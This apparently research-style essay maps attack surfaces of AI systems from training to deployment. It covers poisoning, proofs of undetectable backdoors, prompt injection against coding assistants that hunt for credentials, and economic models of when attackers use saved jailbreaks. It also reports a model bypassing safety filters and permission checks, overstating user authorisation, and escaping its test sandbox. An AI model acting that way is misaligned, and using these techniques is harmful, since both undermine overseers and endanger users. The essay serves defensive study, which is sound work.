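# Attack surfaces of AI systems from training to use, and the timing of attacks

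## The stages of an AI system's life and how attacks are described

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, steer its behaviour, or extract something its owner meant to keep private. The system's *attack surface* is every point at which an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. In ordinary software, the attack surface is mostly the running program and the machines around it. AI systems have a larger one because they learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, much of which comes from strangers, and anyone who can alter that data can influence how the system behaves.

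Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, is older than the chatbot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published in March 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. It also counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Yet some of the attacks that work well in experiments are rarely seen in practice. To find out why, and whether the timing of attacks follows the growth of criminal markets, we first need to know when in a system's life an attacker can reach it.

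### One system, five stages

A coding assistant is a good example because outsiders can reach it at all five stages of its life: data collection, training, evaluation, release and operation. It consists of a large language model (a program that has learned to continue text, including code) and a connection to a programmer's editor, where it reads project files, proposes changes and often runs commands. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the assistant Claude Code, publishes enough about its recent models to show who can reach which parts of such a system.

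Almost anyone can change an AI system's training data at the collection stage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text alone. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; datasets from the code host GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face; pages that the company's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026; licensed and private datasets; and text that other models wrote. A person who publishes a web page or a code repository may therefore contribute a minute share of the training data without asking permission. That person can steal very little this way, because a thief would want the private datasets.

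Training has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across most of the training data and picks up general abilities, both wanted and unwanted. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples and human judgements to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. People outside the developer also contribute to fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, workers from data platforms choose between model answers and probe the model's safety. Because fine-tuning sets are small, one dishonest contributor would control a far larger share of the data than the owner of one web page does in pretraining. Companies that build an assistant on another company's model also inherit whatever the supplier put into it.

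At this stage, attackers can steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the research behind the model. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises a study by Google's threat intelligence group, which saw several extortion operations in the second quarter of 2026. The attackers took models, prompts and source code from organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid.

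Then the developer tests the model. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but outside evaluators also tested versions of the model, some trained against harmful answers and some not. People who supply or run a test can't easily change the model, but they can change what the developer believes about it, for instance if the test answers leak into the training data. *Evaluation gaming* is the general name for raising or lowering a test result without changing what the test is meant to measure. An intruder who took over a tester's account might also gain access to a version that refuses nothing. An error in testing can affect later stages, because the developer uses the results to help decide which protections the released model gets. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or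 biological weapon, though not replace rare experts, so it gave the public version the same biological protections as its predecessor.

Release covers the first days and weeks in which the public or paying customers can use a model. The developer did not choose these users, and relies on *safeguards* (refusal training, filters and account monitoring) to keep them from getting harmful help. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser ones. A new customer cannot alter the weights or the safeguards, but can look for gaps in the safeguards and use them to get harmful help. Anthropic wrote at release that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity way around the safeguards. It also set the cybersecurity filters to block some harmless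 requests, which gave a wider margin of safety while it worked on making the filters more robust.

Once a coding assistant is in use, even more people can influence it, because it reads web pages, documentation and other people's code, and programmers install add-ons for it. Anyone who writes any of this material can try to give the assistant instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports tests of 314 such planted instructions, with success rates between 41% and 84%. The hijacked assistants mapped project folders and searched the disk for cloud passwords and for the keys programmers use to log in to other machines. A conventional attack script may stop when it meets a set-up its author did not foresee, whereas an assistant looks for another way, as its makers built it to do.

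Data from a system's operation can also be collected to train later models. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company, from 24 April, to train on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of individual customers of its assistant Copilot unless they opt out. GitHub exempts business accounts and does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on snippets that arise while somebody works in one. For an attacker, the fourth and fifth stages of one model can therefore also be the first stage of the next.

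### Goals, knowledge and access

A *threat model* is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Vassilev and colleagues define a fixed set of terms for each.

NIST distinguishes four goals for attacks on generative systems, which produce text, images or code. An attack on *availability* keeps legitimate users from getting timely service, for example by planting text that makes an assistant do a long, pointless task before it answers. An attack on *integrity* makes the system serve the attacker's ends, for example by recommending insecure code. An attack on *confidentiality* extracts restricted information, such as training data, the weights or a user's files. NIST calls this "privacy" and includes company secrets. The last goal, *misuse*, has no counterpart in the older taxonomy for systems that only classify or predict. The attacker wants the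 system to work well on a task its owner has forbidden. The attacker may be a paying customer, and the person harmed may never have used the system.

Researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. They often assume white-box knowledge to learn how a system holds up in the worst case, but Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. The distinction is not strict, because an attacker can study one system to attack another. Some attacks developed on a model with public weights also work on closed models.

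An attacker can have four forms of access: control over some of the training data, the ability to send queries, control over resources such as web pages that the model will read while it runs, and control over the model's weights. A backdoor (defined below) generally requires two of these, one to plant the hidden behaviour and another to trigger it. Months may pass between the two steps, and the developer may abandon the model in the meantime.

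In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into only two stages, training and deployment, as most of the research does. Data collection falls under training. They treat evaluation as part of defence, where developers find out how vulnerable a model is, and release as a decision that determines what attackers can reach. Publishing the weights, for instance, gives attackers control over the model. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, has four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate) and includes evaluation in development. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from the French industry bodies Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, has seven stages, including a separate one for testing. Its catalogue of attacks covers testing in less than a page, compared with about fourteen pages for operation and maintenance.

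Two stages, "training" and "deployment", are too few for studying the timing of attacks. An attack on a test would be counted under training and an attack in the week after launch under deployment, though these are two of the moments when attackers might have most reason to hurry or to wait.

There is also a complaint about the taxonomy's goals. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, point out that the same attack can appear under several headings because NIST files it by purpose. Tampering with a model's weights, for example, has three separate identifiers. They prefer to sort attacks by technique and arrive at eleven types. That is easier for an engineer who wants to look something up. Purpose matters more to anyone asking why an attack happens when it does, so the overlap is a price worth paying here. (Catalogues for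 ranking threats, such as the OWASP Top 10, serve yet another need.)

### Five basic terms

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its content before the next developer downloads it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews early work by Schuster and colleagues and by Pearce and colleagues, which established that code-completion models are open to poisoning and that they often produce insecure code. An insecure suggestion is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering, which makes poisoning harder to detect.

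A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In one design that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker poisons the human feedback used in fine-tuning so that a certain word or phrase later switches off the model's refusals. Without the phrase, the model seems normal, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. They also cite experiments in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning and safety training.

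A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might write a forbidden request in a less common language that the model can process but its safety training hardly covered. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. NIST calls this the indirect form; in the direct form, the user types the instructions. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel and has no sure way to tell them apart. *CVE-2026-31854*, an entry in the Debian Linux project's public list of software flaws, describes a case in the code editor Cursor. Before version 2.0, Cursor's model might try to follow instructions on a website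 it visited. Combined with a way around the editor's list of permitted commands, this could make the programmer's computer run commands that the programmer never intended.

A *supply-chain attack* goes through a component that the victim gets from others, such as a dataset, a model file or a software package. In October 2026 Cursor disclosed that users had received tampered versions of the Claude Code extension. These versions tried to install a lasting backdoor on developers' computers, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Affects Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (Maguire, 2026). *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider in. Nobody had altered the model, and "backdoor" here has its older meaning of a secret way into a computer.

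### Attacks on AI, crimes with AI, and models that misbehave on their own

News reports often fail to distinguish these. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA separate the first two by whether criminals act *on* AI, where the system is the target, or *with* AI, where it is a tool. The Google study describes both. A group that Google tracks as UNC6780 attacks AI systems and their users by planting malicious files in the hidden workspace folders of coding assistants, collecting logins for AI tools and selling them to other criminals. Another group used a coding chatbot to build a set of cooperating agents. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the group planned and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. According to Coker, this second group used AI as a tool and did not need to damage or deceive any AI system.

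Attacks on AI systems overlap with attacks that use AI in jailbreaks, which attack a model's safeguards in order to use the model, and in stolen accounts, which criminals take in one crime and use in the next. It is still useful to keep the evidence for each separate, because a rise in AI-written scam email doesn't show how often attackers poison training data.

A model can also misbehave with no attacker present. Anthropic reports that during internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in ten thousand monitored outputs. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The NIST taxonomy and the French white paper both exclude failures without an attacker, which is sensible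 for a catalogue of attacks.

Evaluation has to account for the developer and the model as well as outside attackers, because a misleading score looks the same whether an outsider tampered with the test, the developer trained towards it, or the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Anthropic therefore had to look for deliberate underperformance in its monitoring of internal use, and it found none. Attackers can also exploit the tendencies that such tests uncover. For example, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so an attacker could use a false claim against it.

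### Kinds of evidence

Knowledge of these attacks comes from very different kinds of work. Proofs are the most certain but also the narrowest, since they hold only for systems that meet their assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues note that common machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that several theoretical results so far set limits on defences. Economic models can explain why an attacker would wait or hurry, but their conclusions depend on costs and rewards that researchers mostly have to assume.

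Experiments show that an attack can work, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would try it, because the researcher often starts with access that a criminal would have to gain and runs no risk of arrest. Tests of safeguards can instead underestimate the threat. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these tests may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

Case reports describe real attacks, but only those that someone noticed and decided to publish, and early figures are rough. The 5,000 users in the Cursor case were the company's first estimate of how many people the extension could have affected. A poisoned model that nobody catches produces no report, so a lack of cases may mean that attacks are rare or that they go undetected. Decoy servers, or honeypots, avoid some of this problem because they record what intruders do and don't rely on victims to report it.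 They mostly catch people who scan the internet for any open system, and they miss attackers who have picked a target. Studies of underground forums can date when a product went on sale, but an advertisement doesn't prove that the product works or that anyone bought it, and these studies miss private deals. Surveys reach organisations that would never publish an incident, but respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, and they may define "attack" differently.

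## What can be proved about poisoned training and about testing

In data poisoning, the attacker moves first. The developer then trains on whatever is in the data, and only afterwards does it become clear whether the attack worked. Researchers write this down as a two-level (or "bilevel") optimisation problem:

Choose P, with at most m items, to maximise A(θ(P)),

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P).

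Here D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned items, and D ∪ P is the two together. The attacker's budget is m. The model's weights are θ, and L is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with those weights fits the data. The second line describes the developer, who picks the best-fitting weights without knowing which items are poisoned. A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. For a backdoor, A could be the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the answer the attacker wants. For simple sabotage, it could be the model's error on ordinary inputs.

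The formula defines the best attack but doesn't give a practical way to find it. P affects A only through training, so comparing two sets of poisoned items exactly takes two training runs. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks had to solve the developer's problem exactly, which is possible only for simple models. For neural networks, attackers approximate the solution with a few steps of training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which the attacker trains a model, adjusts the poisoned items and trains again. An outsider who wants to poison a large language model knows neither D nor the exact training recipe and could not afford the runs.

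A defender doesn't need to find it either, only to prove that no P with at most m items can change a given answer.

### A vote that a few bad items cannot overturn

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Their method divides the training data into k separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so an attacker who adds items can't change where other people's data goes. The developer then trains one model on each part. To classify a new input, all k models vote, and the method outputs the class with the most votes. Each added item goes into only one part and can affect only one model, so m added items can change at most m votes.

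Suppose that 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "harmless" over "harmful". In the worst case, each poisoned item switches one model's vote from "harmless" to "harmful", which narrows the gap by two. The answer is safe against 14 added items, which leave the vote at 26 to 24. A fifteenth makes it 25 to 25, and the tie-breaking rule may choose "harmful". The answer is safe against only seven altered items, because altering an item removes one version and inserts another, possibly in a different part of the training data, so each alteration can switch two models' votes.

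The developer can work this out from the data as received, without knowing which items are clean. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not have worked on a model trained without the poison. The guarantee is only that the answer would have been the same without the attack, so the answer may still be wrong.

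Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model sees only a small share of it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's vote was right 70% of the time with 50 parts and 56% with 250. With 50 parts, at least half of the test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so if up to nine training images were inserted or deleted. With 250 parts, the guarantee covered only five insertions or deletions, since weaker models agree less often. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts, accuracy was 96%, and at least half of the test images were correctly classified and safe against 448 changes to the 60,000 training images.

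*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if its conjecture is true, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as little data as possible. That may leave little room for improvement, though constant factors still matter in practice. Assuming that one bad item gives an attacker control of a whole model is pessimistic, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees from far fewer parts by analysing the individual models. That result covers only attackers who change labels, and only very wide networks.

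### Why this does not suit language models

A developer who applied the method to pretraining would have to pretrain k language models, each on a fraction of the text, and run all of them for every answer. Voting on text is also harder than voting on classes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give two reasons. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000^100 different answers of 100 tokens, so the votes scatter. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third.

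Ghitu and Wicker avoided part of this problem by having the models vote token by token or phrase by phrase, and by asking whether an attacker could force a *particular* harmful output. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with about one billion parameters, each on 100 examples, to choose software tools for an agent. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose another valid tool call. The copies picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

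All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

Voting may help even against more poisoning than any proof covers. In another of their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the human-preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can be certified to withstand. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 49%, and the vote reduced this to 6%.

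### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Another way to defend a model is to inspect it after training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that inspection can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

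"Undetectable" here means that no algorithm that runs in a feasible amount of time (technically, time polynomial in the size of the model) can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector is allowed to see.

If the inspector can only send queries, the construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature, and a valid signature changes the model's output. To find even one input with a changed answer, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, which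 most of cryptography already assumes. However, an inspector who can read the weights might notice the checker, because the construction does not hide it.

The stronger result holds even when the inspector can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The company trains honestly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers also rely on the difficulty of these problems. A variant relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few coordinates of noisy data.

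The stronger result does not cover the deep networks in common use. Both results assume that the attacker trains or modifies the model, which gives far more control than publishing a poisoned web page. A client could also rule out the stronger version by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training run. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find better manipulated inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no real advantage.

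Later work has removed some of these limits. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is almost invisible even to an inspector with unlimited computing power, and it works in deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. It lets the key holder find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edited the weights of ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their trigger worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one with added random noise, so it does not rule out detection by a user who can compare the weights with the originals. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the 2022 result to modern image models.

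For language models, the known constructions need indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program computes. Bogdanov et al. and Choudhary et al. both consider this technique far too inefficient for practical use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

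The starting point is a trick for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. A fault planted at x + y no longer matters much, because the user rarely asks the program for x + y directly.

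The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true answers lie close to a straight-line (linear) function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at both and extrapolates to that input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The proof requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which takes little work to check, and the true answers to follow a known kind of pattern. It does not require the model to be trustworthy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for linear and polynomial functions and for one family of yes-or-no functions, and they call this preliminary evidence that the approach could help real models. It is hard to see what the corresponding pattern would be for a request such as "write me a function that parses this file".

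Defence in general also has limits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who must recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, recognising the trigger is as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic computing power, it is easier than learning, but impossible for functions complex enough to support obfuscation.

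### What an outsider can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only contribute data is in a weaker position. Suppose the secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned data to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

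Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule mixed all 16 positions using secret weights. Both sides scored about 50% on it, which is chance level, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

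The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. More importantly for a defender, it assumes a supply of examples with and without the trigger. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no such supply, and even full access to the weights doesn't automatically provide one. Tools that scan models for backdoors try to provide the missing examples. So an outsider who poisons labels can't rely on cryptography to hide the rule, but can still choose a trigger that almost never appears.

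### How many tests it takes

If a fraction p of inputs contain the trigger, n independent, randomly chosen tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the trigger, and it would take about three million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and at the same rate every billion would contain about a thousand triggers.

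Solving the same formula for p shows that after 100,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that p is below about three in 100,000.

This case is favourable to the tester, because it assumes the model misbehaves every time it sees the trigger and the tester recognises the misbehaviour. Language models choose words partly at random, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. If a backdoor fired on only one in 10,000 triggered inputs, the 100,000 tests would miss it 99.999% of the time. An attacker can also make p far smaller than one in a million, for example by using a random string of ten lower-case letters as the trigger. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so ordinary users will essentially never type the chosen one.

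Testers can do better than sampling at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to forecast failures that would appear only at a larger scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to steer its search towards failures, and warns that finding a failure is different from estimating how often it happens. Such methods are promising for accidental failures, which may have near misses that point towards them, but a planted trigger may have none. No feasible search will find a trigger for the signature backdoor, because that would amount to forging a signature.

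Proofs can therefore set limits on what inspection will find and guarantee some answers against a stated number of bad items, but they assume an attacker. The two-level problem limits the attacker to m items and leaves out the cost of placing them, the risk of arrest and the date of the attack. Similarly, a guarantee against 14 items doesn't show how likely anyone is to plant them. The theorems bear on timing in one respect, which is that the owner of a truly undetectable backdoor doesn't need to use it before scanners improve. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the attacker would gain and how long the model will stay in use.

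## Economic models of when attackers strike

Someone who has a hidden backdoor or a jailbreak can choose when to use it. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple formula for the best time to use a jailbreak. It suggests that some attackers may be holding back strong jailbreaks until more capable AI models arrive. If so, today's safeguards are less effective than they appear.

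### The best time to use a jailbreak

Suppose an attacker has a strong jailbreak and can use it once. If the attacker waits, it may stop working, because the developer improves its filters, because someone else finds and reports it, or because it fails on later AI models. But later models can also do more harmful work, so a jailbreak that survives will be worth more. The essay combines the two effects:

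U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

Here D is the wait in months, and U is the expected value of the jailbreak relative to using it today. The half-life h is the time by which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of having stopped working, and t is the time in which AI capabilities double. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Each doubling of capability adds the same amount to that value, so a working jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

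To find the best wait, compare what the attacker loses and gains per month as a share of the current value. The loss is always ln 2/h. The gain is 1/(t + D), which shrinks over time because each month adds the same amount to a larger total. Waiting pays until the two are equal:

D* = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative.

A jailbreak that decays in this way has an average lifetime of h/ln 2, so the rule is to wait for that lifetime minus one doubling time.

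The essay uses t = 4.3 months. If a jailbreak has a half-life of three months, the chance that it still works falls at a rate of 23.1% a month, while its value if it works grows at first by 23.3% a month, so the best wait is about a day. With a half-life of 12 months, the chance falls at only 5.8% a month. Growth in value takes 13 months to slow to that rate, so the best wait is 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much, so the attacker can expect 1.9 times what it would earn today.

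The figure for t comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length doubled every 131 days for AI models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different set of tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months. METR's tasks are no longer hard enough for recent models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. However, t makes little difference to long waits. With a 12-month half-life, the best wait is 14.4 months if capabilities double every 89 days and 12.5 months if they double every 4.8 months.

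It is a much bigger assumption that criminal income grows in step with these doublings. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a fraudster who needs convincing emails may have had a good enough model for years.

### Why many attackers would not wait

The formula gives money next year the same value as money today. That might suit an intelligence agency, but it hardly suits a criminal who needs money soon. The essay does not account for this difference. The extensions below are not in the essay either, and each changes one of its assumptions.

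If an attacker discounts future income at a rate of r per month, waiting costs ln 2/h + r per month instead of ln 2/h, and the best wait becomes

D* = 1/(ln 2/h + r) − t, or zero if that is negative.

At r = 0.1, income a year away is worth 30% of the same income today. The rate can also include the monthly risk of arrest or of losing the business. The table uses t = 4.3.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait with no discounting | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it today | Best wait with r = 0.1 |
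|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 99% | 1.0 times | none |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times | about 10 days |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times | 2 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times | 3.5 months |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times | 4.7 months |

An attacker this impatient would wait at most 5.7 months, even if the jailbreak lasted forever. With a 12-month half-life, the two-month wait raises the discounted value by only 7%.

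The 10% is only an illustration, but there are reasons to think that many criminals are impatient. According to a post by cybercrime researchers on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay its members and develop new products out of its profits. *Crime is boring* describes cybercrime as an industry that leaves much of its tedious maintenance work to badly paid contractors. Some groups are less short of money. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercriminal groups that operate much like firms, including DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. Such groups could probably wait a year, but they might not have chosen to, since they already had a profitable business.

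The result also changes if the value of a jailbreak doubles with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by a fixed amount. Then

U(D) = 2^(D/t − D/h) × e^(−rD),

and there is no longer a best wait of a few months. Without discounting, an attacker should use the jailbreak now if h is shorter than t and otherwise keep waiting. With t = 4.3 and h = 12, the expected value doubles every 6.7 months of waiting. Discounting creates a sharp dividing line at about 10.3% a month. An attacker with a rate of 9% waits indefinitely, while one with a rate of 11% acts today. In reality the value must level off at some point, because there is only so much money to steal, and a patient attacker would act around then. The author of *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* acknowledges that value could grow faster or slower than the formula assumes. So the 13 months is not a forecast.

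I think the single use is the weakest assumption, though it is easy to miss.

 A criminal can use most jailbreaks repeatedly, and earns money for as long as they last. Suppose that income grows with capability as in the original formula, and that a jailbreak lasts on average L months if the attacker keeps it secret and M months once the attacker starts using it. The best wait is then

D* = L − M − t, or zero if that is negative.

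A half-life of 12 months gives L = 17.3. If the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak within a month of its first use, the attacker should wait 12 months. If it survives six months of use, the best wait is seven months, or zero if r = 0.1. If use doesn't shorten its life, the attacker never gains by waiting. A developer who rarely fixes anything therefore gives attackers no reason to save jailbreaks, since using them rarely gets them blocked. This reverses an implication of the essay's original formula, in which the long half-life of jailbreaks under such a developer encourages attackers to save them.

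Attackers also have little reason to save an attack they can easily replace. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research involving one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading AI models by combining simple public techniques. Hoarding makes sense only for jailbreaks that take a lot of work to find. Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, in a talk summarised as *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), reported that the time needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

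### Will it work on the next model?

From an attacker's point of view, capabilities jump when a developer releases a new AI model rather than growing smoothly, and a saved jailbreak has to still work on the new model. If the new model would double the jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on it. Under the essay's assumption of steady growth, the next doubling raises the value from two units to three, so the chance has to be above two thirds.

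The evidence on these chances is mixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with the attacker imitating a human tester, and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is a bigger problem for someone who relies on an old attacking model than for someone who can switch to a newer one. Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation) and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Whether a saved jailbreak still works may therefore depend more on what the developer has fixed than on how capable the new model is.

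Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but researchers often have nowhere to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but under confidentiality agreements that may prevent researchers from warning other developers about the flaw. Jailbreaks have a longer half-life when reporting is poor. Researchers can shorten it by publishing on social media, but that gives everyone the jailbreak before developers can fix it.

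### What stockpiled software flaws suggest

Only the groups that hold stockpiles of jailbreaks can see them, but there are data on a stockpile of software flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a state's hackers.

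The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. If flaws became public at a constant rate, with the same average, these figures would be 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the essay's assumption of a constant rate fits software reasonably well, apart from some extra early disclosures. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

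With an average life of 6.9 years, the jailbreak formula gives a best wait of about six and a half years, which shows how far the comparison with software can mislead. A software maker has to persuade millions of people to install a fix, whereas the developer of a hosted AI model can change its filters for everyone at once and look through the requests it receives. If a model's weights are public, however, nobody can recall the copies, and a jailbreak may work on them forever. An attacker still gains nothing by waiting, because those copies don't become more capable.

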